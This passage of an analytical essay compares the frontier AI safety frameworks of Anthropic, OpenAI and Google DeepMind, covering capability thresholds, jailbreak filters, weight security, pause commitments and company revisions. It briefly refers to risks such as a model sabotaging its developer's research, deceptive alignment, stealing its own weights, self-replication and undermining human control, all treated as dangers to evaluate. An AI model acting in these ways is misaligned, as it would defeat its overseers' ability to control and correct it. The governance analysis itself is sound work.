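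A year later, Anthropic reviewed how well it had complied. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) reports that one round of tests had finished three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. In one area, the tests had not been designed to provide the sixfold margin, because nobody knew how to calculate it with confidence. The delay hardly matters, but the missing margin does, because the policy's safety calculation depends on it.

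Version 2.0, released in October 2024, dropped the fixed margin and lengthened the interval between tests to six months. It also required Anthropic to make the case that each model was far enough below each threshold, rather than rely on tests chosen in advance. Of these changes, this one mattered most when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.

### The if-then commitment applied to Claude Opus 4

A model reached this threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific education, such as an undergraduate degree, to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had concluded that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, was sufficiently far below the threshold. But the model had improved on tasks related to biological weapons, and the company decided to prepare the Level 3 protections for its next top model whether or not it turned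 out to need them.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on several proxy tests, including tasks about acquiring viruses. Some outside experts who tried to get dangerous help from the model said it behaved differently in kind from any they had tested. Anthropic could not tell whether the model had crossed the threshold, and finding out would take longer than the company wanted to wait. It could rule out a need for Level 4 protections but not for Level 3, so in May 2025 it released the model with Level 3 protections as a precaution. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4, launched at the same time, had not come close to the threshold.

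The main new safeguard was a pair of filters, themselves language models, that check what users send and what Claude writes and can stop an answer midway. To build them, Anthropic listed prohibited uses, clearly acceptable uses, and acceptable uses that touched on weapons. It had a model generate examples of each and trained the filters on them. The filters at first covered only biological weapons.

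Anthropic's experts thought the danger lay in long projects with many steps that can fail, on which a beginner would need repeated help. The filters are therefore not mainly meant to keep single facts secret, such as the formula for the nerve agent sarin, which anyone can look up. The company concentrated instead on universal jailbreaks, tricks that reliably get a model to answer most questions in a forbidden area. It paid outsiders to report them and ran slower, more accurate checks on past conversations. When it found a jailbreak, it aimed to fix the filters within days or weeks by generating many variations of the attack and training on them. Vetted organisations with a legitimate need could get exemptions.

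When Anthropic announced the change, it said that it protected the weights with more than 100 separate controls, including a requirement that two people approve access to them. A less common control limited how fast data could leave the computers that held the weights. Because the file was so large, an intruder who had broken in would need a long time to copy it and would be easier to catch.

Anthropic had also narrowed the requirement shortly beforehand. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect on 14 May, removed sophisticated insiders from the Level 3 security standard. The company argued that a weapons disaster was more likely to come from a jailbreak available to thousands of people than from one employee stealing a file. That is plausible, but relaxing a standard days before having to meet it invites suspicion. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its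 safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum from the time of the launch, pointed out that such plans remain voluntary.

The if-then commitment worked in this case, in that Anthropic probably built its safeguards earlier or more thoroughly than it would have without the policy. Because Anthropic began early, the safeguards were ready when the model was, and the company never had to consider a pause. The filters needed moderately more computing power and sometimes blocked innocent questions, but these were much smaller drawbacks than withholding a finished model would have been.

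### What "cannot rule out" does to the burden of proof

The rule Anthropic applied in 2025 required it to add safeguards unless somebody could show that a model was sufficiently far below the danger threshold. Suppose testers think there is a one-in-five chance that a model could help a beginner make a biological weapon. Anthropic's rule would require further protection, while a company that waited for proof of danger would release the model without it.

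The difference grows as testing gets harder. Poor tests benefit a developer that needs proof of danger before it acts, because a test that finds nothing permits a release. But they cost money if the developer needs proof of safety, which gives it a reason to improve them. At least for this threshold, Anthropic had accepted the opposite burden of proof to the one Brundage accused OpenAI of setting up.

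Anthropic still judged its own evidence, and it said it might remove the protections if it later found that Opus 4 was below the threshold. The rule is also much easier to follow when the safeguard is a filter. If the safeguards for Opus 4 had not been ready, Anthropic would have had to hold the model back, possibly for as long as it remained unsure whether the model had reached the threshold. A company under commercial pressure will find it far harder to delay a model over an unconfirmed risk than to add a filter.

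Anthropic's caution also failed to persuade anyone else. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" around biological weapons. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory to get better evidence, but the results were also ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such studies finish. Being unable to rule out the risk was reason enough for Anthropic to protect its own model, but it was a weak argument for governments or competitors to act.

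In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI that can do AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and relied on more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, which was close to what the policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic replaced the whole policy two weeks later.

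### Version 3.0 and the end of the pause promise

In every version of the policy before 3.0, Anthropic promised not to train or release a sufficiently dangerous model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote that it could not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

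Anthropic's own plans are similar to the industry recommendations for weapons that already exist, against which it promised to keep protections at least as strong as those it introduced for Opus 4. The two differ more for models that could automate AI research. The industry recommendation is to make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. Anthropic plans to pursue ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of all critical development work, and test its models' behaviour systematically. These steps are worthwhile, but Anthropic could complete them all and still have a model that a foreign intelligence service could steal.

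The remaining part of the pause promise is in an appendix about competitors. It applies to "highly capable" models, which version 3.0 defined as those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year.

| What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and no competitor is about to | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
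| All competitors that have such a model, or soon will, can argue strongly that they have contained the risk | Match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Anthropic promises no delay if it is in a close race against a careless competitor, a situation that the table omits and that people who worry about a race fear most. Before 2026, a pause depended on Anthropic's own model and safeguards. Now it also depends on what other companies are doing, and Anthropic concedes that it will often have too little information about that.

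Anthropic replaced the old promise with two kinds of document. One, a Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and public policy. The company publicly grades itself on these goals but does not treat them as binding. One goal was to find jailbreaks more effectively than the hundreds of outsiders in its reward programme. By April, Anthropic reported that it had met two of its goals, by launching its ambitious security projects and completing an internal report on how long it should keep data. Both were among the easier goals, since a company could meet them without making anything safer.

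The Risk Reports look more useful. Every three to six months, Anthropic has to publish its view of the total danger from its models and explain why it thinks the benefits justify that danger. If it argues that competitors would create the same danger anyway, it must say so, describe what it has done to warn the public, and get approval from its board and the Trust. Anthropic (2025) had tried the format on Opus 4 and published METR's review with the report, but version 3.0 required outside review only when a report both covers a highly capable model and omits information a safety researcher would need.

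### Reasons and criticism

Anthropic's central reason is a collective action problem. If one developer stops to build safeguards while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that stopped loses influence and the ability to do research on the best models. The company was founded on this argument and now applies it to its main restriction. Anthropic admitted that such a situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

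Anthropic also said in its announcement that its tests were too ambiguous to convince outsiders, and that American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. It added that the safeguards needed at higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but said this would have gone against the policy's purpose.

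Anthropic also claimed that its attempt to start a "race to the top" had partly succeeded. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version, and California, New York and the European Union had begun to require developers to publish such frameworks. Anthropic deserves part of the credit, although the British government also pressed companies for such policies in 2023.

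Press coverage focused on what Anthropic had removed. Semafor reported in February 2026 that the company had eased its restrictions to avoid slowing development, and Transformer, a publication about AI policy, headlined its article "The end of voluntary pauses". Chris Painter, METR's policy director, who had read a draft, told *TIME* that the change was understandable but that he saw it as a sign that society was not prepared for the dangers. He also worried that without fixed thresholds the risk could rise gradually, with no single moment that caused alarm.

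*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research centre GovAI, is more favourable. It welcomes the new reports but notes that they still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to say about itself. It also considers it better to be honest about constraints than to retain promises the company would not follow in practice. The main risk it identifies is that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

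Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the new version in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected some people to be upset, but argued that the company had never made its commitments irrevocable. He said it had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He is right that Anthropic could always amend the text, but the exception in the 2023 version set a much higher bar than ordinary competition. It applied only if a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe, and Anthropic would have invoked it only after consulting governments.

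GovAI's point about honesty is persuasive but incomplete. A promise that a company will break under pressure is worse than none if others rely on it. But the old promise could in principle have started a race to the top, because another company could copy it without waiting for anyone. If every developer copied version 3.0, each would look for evidence about the others, and none would have to stop in a close race.

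In April, after readers asked for clarification, Anthropic added that it remained free to pause in other circumstances and would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. This shows willingness but isn't a commitment, since any company is free to pause.

### The thresholds in use in 2026

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, has two weapons thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached a similar threshold. CB-2 concerns new weapons that could cause a disaster comparable to COVID-19 or worse. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

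Until May 2026, a model met the threshold if it could significantly help such a team. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the new wording "a strictly harder threshold to pass" and therefore a weakening of the policy. He doubts that scarce experts are the only obstacle that matters. He is right that the change weakens the policy, because a model might speed up every stage of a weapons project without replacing the leading specialist. But the new wording is easier to test, because evaluators can ask whether a model does a particular expert's job, whereas "significantly help" is open to many interpretations. Still, Anthropic itself decided to make the threshold harder to reach while its models were improving quickly.

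The threshold for AI research has proved even harder to define. Under version 3.4, Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also considers the threshold met if AI progress has doubled in speed, or is about to, for reasons that plausibly have a lot to do with automation and seem likely to speed progress up further. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold.

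Anthropic clarified in July that progress at a constant or falling pace would not cross the threshold, even if it would have been far slower without AI. The company wants to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. But if people run out of easy improvements while models take over more of the work, the overall pace might hardly change. Anthropic could then depend on its models for most of its research without crossing the threshold.

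In September 2026 Anthropic applied these definitions in its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026), which treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had described in another card three weeks earlier, and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below CB-2. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the expanded biological safeguards it already used on its other leading public models.

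On AI research, the company found that Opus 5.5 was still far from able to replace its scientists and engineers. Its internal measures did not show that AI had doubled the pace of development for a sustained period. It said outside testing was consistent with this, and METR was among the evaluators that had examined the model before release. The conclusion still depends largely on judgement. Mowshowitz had complained in *Claude Opus 5*, about a model released in July, that the tests of autonomous work were "fully saturated", meaning that the models had become too good for the tests to measure their ability.

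Because Opus 5.5 did not count as highly capable, the two promises to delay in the appendix on competitors did not apply to it, and neither did the automatic requirement for an outside review of the Risk Report. The burden of proof had also shifted since 2025, when Anthropic had to act on Opus 4 because it could not show that the model was safely below a threshold. In version 3.4, the research threshold counts as met if Anthropic determines that a model has crossed it, so an inconclusive result alone no longer triggers anything.

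## The frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic cited the frameworks of its two main competitors as evidence that its "race to the top" had partly worked. OpenAI published its framework three months after Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Like Anthropic, both defined levels of dangerous capability in advance and tied safeguards to them. But they chose different dangers to track, and both now allow a competitor's carelessness to affect how much protection their own models need.

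### OpenAI's scale from Low to Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered four categories of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy, which included a model's ability to copy itself or do AI research without people. OpenAI rated each model Low, Medium, High or Critical in every category.

| Level | Weapons | Persuasion |
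|---|---|---|
| Low | About as useful as a textbook or search engine | As persuasive as a low-quality article |
| Medium | Helps existing experts make a known weapon | As persuasive as a newspaper opinion piece |
| High | Helps someone with basic training make a known weapon, or an expert develop a new one | As persuasive as someone who can change a whole country |
| Critical | Helps anyone make a known weapon, helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or does all the work itself with laboratory equipment | Can get almost anyone to act against their own interest |

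OpenAI scored each model twice, first as a worst-case version without safeguards, fine-tuned for the particular misuse, and then with its safeguards in place. OpenAI could release a model only if its second score was Medium or lower in every category, and could develop it further only if that score was High or lower. A model that scored High without safeguards could therefore still be released if filters, or a rule limiting it to trusted customers, lowered its score to Medium. Work that made a model safer could continue whatever its score.

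In one of OpenAI's worked examples, a model is forecast to reach Critical in cybersecurity within six months, once its training finishes, and OpenAI would have to stop training until it had safeguards that kept the risk at High or below. OpenAI also promised to repeat its tests whenever effective compute more than doubled, whereas Anthropic had chosen a fourfold increase.

A preparedness team ran the tests and sent monthly reports to a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff. The group advised the chief executive, Sam Altman, who made the final decision and could act without its advice. The board could reverse his decisions, but it was in a weak position to do so in December 2023, just after its failed attempt to dismiss him.

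*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, an early review, welcomed the document but criticized it as vague in several places and argued that the Critical thresholds were too high. The argument about thresholds is strongest for autonomy, where a model counted as Critical if it could steal its own weights despite OpenAI's security at the time. A ban on further training would come rather late for such a model, so the rule depended on OpenAI forecasting the danger correctly.

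### What the 2025 version changed

In February 2025, OpenAI's *Paris Summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025) still described the old limits on release and development. Two months later, OpenAI replaced them with its new *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which tracks only three categories and has only two levels, High and Critical.

| Category | High | Critical | Required at High |
|---|---|---|---|
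| Biology and chemistry | Meaningfully helps someone with basic technical training create a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people | Security controls, and safeguards against misuse before release |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of significant flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | The same, plus safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment |
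| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Security controls |

If a model reaches the Critical level in any of the three categories, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI writes that standard itself, so it decides what would end the halt. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from the time, noted that OpenAI had not yet specified its response to the Critical thresholds. OpenAI expected to update the document before any model reached that level. It was still rewriting the document in August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness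 Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity.

OpenAI also stopped scoring models a second time with their safeguards in place, reasonably calling that method flawed. A model that refuses every test question gets a low score, but an effective jailbreak would make it dangerous again. OpenAI now tests each safeguard separately, for instance by measuring how quickly its monitors catch an abuser, and the Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. This is better engineering, but it gives outsiders less to check. Under the old rule, a model that scored above Medium with its safeguards in place could not go on sale, whereas nobody outside OpenAI can say exactly how much the safeguards must now reduce the risk.

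OpenAI said it had dropped the Low and Medium levels because its staff did not use them operationally. This reason is odd for Medium, which had been the highest level at which OpenAI could release a model. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* argued that the lower levels had also helped people think about how dangerous different models were, even if every new model was likely to reach Medium anyway.

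OpenAI now tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons, long-range autonomy and self-replication from the tracked list to a list of research topics, which it promised to study further but with weaker obligations. Nuclear weapons are hard to study without classified information, and a would-be builder still needs scarce material, so moving them was reasonable. Moving self-replication is harder to justify, given that OpenAI had commissioned a test for it before releasing GPT-4.

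*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed persuasion from the framework and left it to OpenAI's rules for model behaviour, its restrictions on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. Goldman and Kahn (2025) wrote in the headline of *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI "no longer sees mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk". The change follows from OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that swung a national election might cause neither. But OpenAI had rated that danger High in 2023, and fake news had been its main worry about GPT-2.

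In May 2026 OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a document separate from its Preparedness Framework, to meet new laws in California and the European Union. It lists harmful manipulation and loss of control among its risk tiers. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

Outside checks became looser as well. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that independent auditors would check its evaluations, at intervals set by the advisory group or on request. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI seeks outside testing if it thinks a release warrants testing and suitable testers are available. The 2025 version also has no monthly report from a dedicated team. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the *Financial Times* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI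 says the team remains.

### When a competitor is careless

The most disputed addition lets OpenAI lower its own safeguards in an area if another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability there and doesn't protect it comparably. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm this and judge that its change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's, and share information to show that they are.

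The clause changes the safeguards but not the capability thresholds. OpenAI still measures a model's help with biology against the tools available in 2021, so a High model stays High even if a competitor releases a dangerous model.

If another company published the weights of a model that could coach a beginner through making a known pathogen, anyone could download it and nobody could withdraw it. OpenAI's filters would then prevent few attacks while still blocking some legitimate biologists, so relaxing them might do little additional harm. OpenAI had reasoned similarly in November 2019, when it released the full GPT-2 after others had published larger models. A company losing customers to a less careful competitor may also lower its safeguards whatever it has promised, and it is better if a rule requires it to disclose the change.

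But a second dangerous model usually adds risk even when one already exists. The competitor's model may be less reliable or harder to use, and OpenAI has far more users than most companies. If the competitor runs its model as a service, it could also fix its filters a week later, after OpenAI had already weakened its own. OpenAI's clause does not distinguish between released weights, which nobody can recall, and a service, which its owner can repair. The argument for relaxing safeguards is good when the competitor has released weights but poor when it runs a service.

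Two companies that both followed the requirement to stay more careful than the competitor could not keep undercutting each other. However, both could lower their standards until they were only slightly more careful than the least careful developer, which needs no clause to lower its own. In 2023, Anthropic had tried to avoid this by leaving other companies' models out of its measure of added danger.

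OpenAI also judges for itself whether it has met the conditions, and it would struggle to check a competitor's private monitoring. Even without the clause, the advisory group considers the risk that other companies' models already create in every ordinary decision about whether safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI does not require itself to announce the effect. The clause therefore covers open changes to the rules better than it covers gradually looser interpretations of them.

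### The first High classifications

OpenAI first treated a product as High in July 2025, when it launched ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and operate software for its user. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a beginner cause severe biological harm, but it applied the High safeguards for biology and chemistry as a precaution, much as Anthropic had done two months earlier with Claude Opus 4.

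OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, including some with legitimate uses, and then added two layers of monitoring. A fast classifier flagged conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model checked those for prohibited kinds of help and could block the content. OpenAI could suspend the accounts of users who kept seeking such help, and it offered outsiders $25,000 for a single jailbreak that defeated the protections across a set of ten questions. The design resembled Anthropic's filters, which is some evidence that the companies were converging on the same safeguards.

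OpenAI next applied its High level to cybersecurity, when it released the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. Treating the model as High was again a precaution, because OpenAI lacked definitive evidence that it could automate a cyberattack from start to finish. GPT-5.3-Codex was also the first model that OpenAI had directly trained to find flaws in software.

Refusing all sensitive cybersecurity requests would also block security engineers who need this help. OpenAI therefore combined safety training and automated monitoring with Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that required people to verify their identity to use the more sensitive abilities. OpenAI could send suspicious requests from other users to a less capable model. It also used its investigations of known attackers to find and remove abusive accounts.

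Neither classification prevented a release, just as the Level 3 protections had not prevented the release of Claude Opus 4. When OpenAI prepared for Astra, a later model, it followed the procedure it had used for biology, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

The GPT-5.3-Codex launch also exposed a badly written rule in OpenAI's framework. The rule lists safeguards against misalignment as a requirement for large-scale internal deployment of models rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI argued that it needed these safeguards only if the model could also act alone over long periods. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaking its own framework and therefore a California law that requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. OpenAI said that it had complied and that the wording was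 ambiguous.

The requirement itself does not make long-range autonomy a condition, which supports the critics, but the explanation printed beside it mentions long-range autonomy, which supports OpenAI. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had indicated this ambiguity in 2025 by ending its summary of the requirement with the word "probably". The dispute shows how much a company gains from interpreting a rule that it also wrote, and the exact wording of such rules matters far more when a law enforces them.

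### Google DeepMind's early warnings

Google DeepMind built its framework around critical capability levels. Each level is the minimum capability a model would need to cause severe harm in a particular way if nobody added safeguards. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) announced the first version on 17 May 2024. That version had seven levels across autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research, according to the critique *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*. A model reached the first autonomy level, for example, if it could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware.

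Google planned to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. Like Anthropic's tests, these were meant to leave a safety margin. At the time, the company described the risks as "beyond the reach of present-day models" (quoted in Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*), so its commitments concerned future models.

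Google has revised the framework three times:

- Version 2.0, from February 2025, added an approach to deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims (AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) summarises it).
- Version 3.0 followed in September 2025. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, explained that it added a critical level for harmful manipulation and extended safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research.
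- Version 3.1, from April 2026, introduced a lower set of thresholds for significant but less than severe harm, and raised the recommended protection of model weights against insiders and well-funded criminals.

Google added manipulation to its framework five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own. The two companies disagreed about whether much the same danger could be catastrophic. Google's manipulation level is exploratory, and the company says it may change the level substantially, so the practical difference may be smaller than it appears.

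Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses early-warning tests with an alert threshold set slightly below each critical level. The alert is meant to trigger when a model, or a successor, might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. Google then studies how close the model is and prepares a response, usually better security or stronger safeguards on the model's use. If Google concludes that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, it may move the alert threshold instead. That is sensible if the original threshold was too low, but a company in a hurry could also do it to avoid acting on a valid alert.

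A model that reaches a critical level needs a safety case, a structured argument that its safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level, before general release. Google also considers competitors at this point, reasoning that its own release probably adds little risk if another public model is just as capable and has few safeguards. Unlike OpenAI, it does not promise to announce that it relied on this argument or to remain more careful than the competitor. For security, it may also be enough to match what other companies do for similar models. Google's version is therefore more permissive than OpenAI's clause, although it has attracted much less attention.

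One of the new lower thresholds concerns stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it if Google cannot rule out that, without extra safeguards, the model could significantly undermine human control. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an assessment by a member of GovAI's team, calls this arguably the most important of the new thresholds but says its definition is vague. The assessment is favourable overall, particularly about the earlier warnings, but it criticises the new governance section for not stating who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. OpenAI, by contrast, names its chief executive as the decision-maker.

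### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

By the spring of 2025, Google's tests had found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its strongest model, had passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks but had not reached any critical level. Google had designed the threshold to give warning before a model reached the critical level. It thought that a later version might do so within months, and said it was speeding up its work on safeguards.

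The public learned about it late. Google had opened the model to users on 25 March 2025 without a model card, Google's term for a system card. The company had promised the White House in 2023 to publish reports on major new models, and at the Seoul summit in 2024 it had promised to be open about how it handled severe risks. When journalists asked about the missing card, Google said that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available.

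Google published a six-page card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. Outside experts called it sparse, and it did not mention the Frontier Safety Framework. Google published the results on dangerous capabilities in later documentation. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them and that its models went through rigorous checks, including by Britain's AI Security Institute.

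Google's reply addressed whether it had tested the model, but the complaint was mainly that nobody outside the company could see the results. Calling a release experimental does not make it safer if the public can use it. There is no sign that the delay caused harm, and Google may well have tested the model thoroughly. Still, a safety report is most useful before or at release, when customers and governments can act on it. Google's current framework requires it to assess a new frontier model before the first release outside the company, except for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers, but sets no date for publishing the results.

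Google's practice has improved more than its written rules. Its October 2026 safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon*, includes assessments against the critical levels, independent outside testing and a trusted-access programme. In a review also titled *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the report's length of 217 pages and noted that Google could not rule out that the model had reached various thresholds. But he found that Google chose whichever older model made a comparison look best, and that many of the scores were impossible to interpret, which makes the report less informative than its length suggests.

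### Requirements at each stage

Both frameworks are strictest about release, and neither requires a developer to pass a test before it starts training. OpenAI's Critical level can stop development, which makes it the main exception to this focus on release. Google lets a model at a critical level continue training as long as the company judges the weights secure enough. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate measures for research, internal deployment and release, beginning with sandboxes that contain models during research. The table below covers only the two frameworks' requirements.

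| Stage | OpenAI, April 2025 version | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before and during training | No test before training starts. Security controls at High. At Critical, a halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No test before training starts. At a critical level, security that Google judges adequate |
| Before internal deployment | Tests for agents that substantially advance capability. At High in cybersecurity, safeguards against misalignment for large-scale use, though OpenAI reads this more narrowly | A risk review before high-risk uses of models that reach the thresholds for AI research or stealth. No such review for the misuse thresholds |
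| Before release | Tests of every covered model. At High in biology or cybersecurity, safeguards that sufficiently minimise severe harm. The chief executive decides | An assessment of every new frontier model, except for some low-risk releases. At a critical level, safeguards and a safety case that an internal body accepts |

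## Whether written frameworks hold when companies revise them

On 21 May 2024, four days after Google DeepMind published its framework, the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul that sixteen companies had agreed to write such frameworks. The signatories included the three companies that already had one, as well as Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, xAI, the French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu.

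*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, reproduced in full by AGORA (2024), goes further than the promises to the White House, which had required tests but no particular response to a bad result. Each company agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and to explain what it would do when a model reached one. It also agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below the threshold. The signatories wrote that their approaches "may evolve" and promised to publish any changes with their reasons. Companies have since revised their approaches much more than they have explained the revisions.

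### Who published a framework

The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris, and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives the deadline as 10 February 2025. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) lists twelve developers with a framework, and seven of them published their first version between 3 and 17 February. The deadline evidently prompted those seven to publish, although Cohere was a day late and Nvidia a week late. xAI met the deadline with a document marked as a draft and published a final version in August.

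The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an assessment by an expert panel that Yoshua Bengio chairs, described the growth more generously, stating that the number of companies with frameworks had more than doubled in 2025. That is true, but nearly all the growth took place in the two weeks around the deadline. METR had already counted twelve companies in March 2025, and Zhu's count was still twelve in September 2026.

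Four more companies signed after the summit, bringing the total to twenty. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that eight of the twenty have not kept the promise to publish. METR's December 2025 list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six that had published nothing suitable: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's document dealt with AI that runs on devices such as phones. No government penalised any of them, because the commitments were voluntary.

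Some important developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, never signed the Seoul commitments. That December, those two and fifteen other Chinese companies made a separate pledge to assess their models before release and test them throughout their use. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey that found only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published any results from their risk evaluations.

Publishing a framework was not enough to fulfill the promise. Nine days after the deadline, the Midas Project (2025), the watchdog group that later accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, reported that most of the original sixteen companies, including Meta and xAI, had not fulfilled every part of it.

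### What Meta, Microsoft and xAI wrote

The twelve documents have much in common, partly because the later ones borrowed from the earlier ones. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) finds safeguards for release in all twelve and capability thresholds in nine. Nine companies describe when they would halt a release, and eight describe when they would halt development.

Meta's first framework covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta imagined particular ways a catastrophe might happen and rated a model by how much it would contribute to them. Meta would not release a model that reached the high level, and would stop developing one that reached the critical level if it could not reduce the risk.

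Microsoft's framework used four risk levels, from low to critical, much like OpenAI's original scale. The framework covered weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy, which includes AI research. A model was rated high risk if, for instance, it gave a person with a scientific education meaningful help in making a known weapon. Microsoft preferred verbal descriptions to numbers because it thought the science was too young for precise limits.

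xAI relied more on numbers. Its framework addressed malicious use and loss of control, and by December 2025 it included a rule that xAI would release a system only if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model lies. Outsiders could check such a rule easily, which is unusual, but a model that lied in 49% of cases would have passed. xAI also described its thresholds and procedures as ones it "may utilize", so even this undemanding number was hard to call a promise.

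### Scores out of 65 criteria

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, compared all twelve frameworks with an ideal drawn from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria and gave a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores.

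In their ideal framework, a company first states how much risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity, such as no more than a one-in-a-million chance each year of an accident that kills a thousand people. It then works out which test results would indicate that a model was approaching that limit, and how well its safeguards would have to perform to keep the risk within it. If the safeguards fall short, the company pauses. Outsiders can then dispute the limit, the tests or the link between them.

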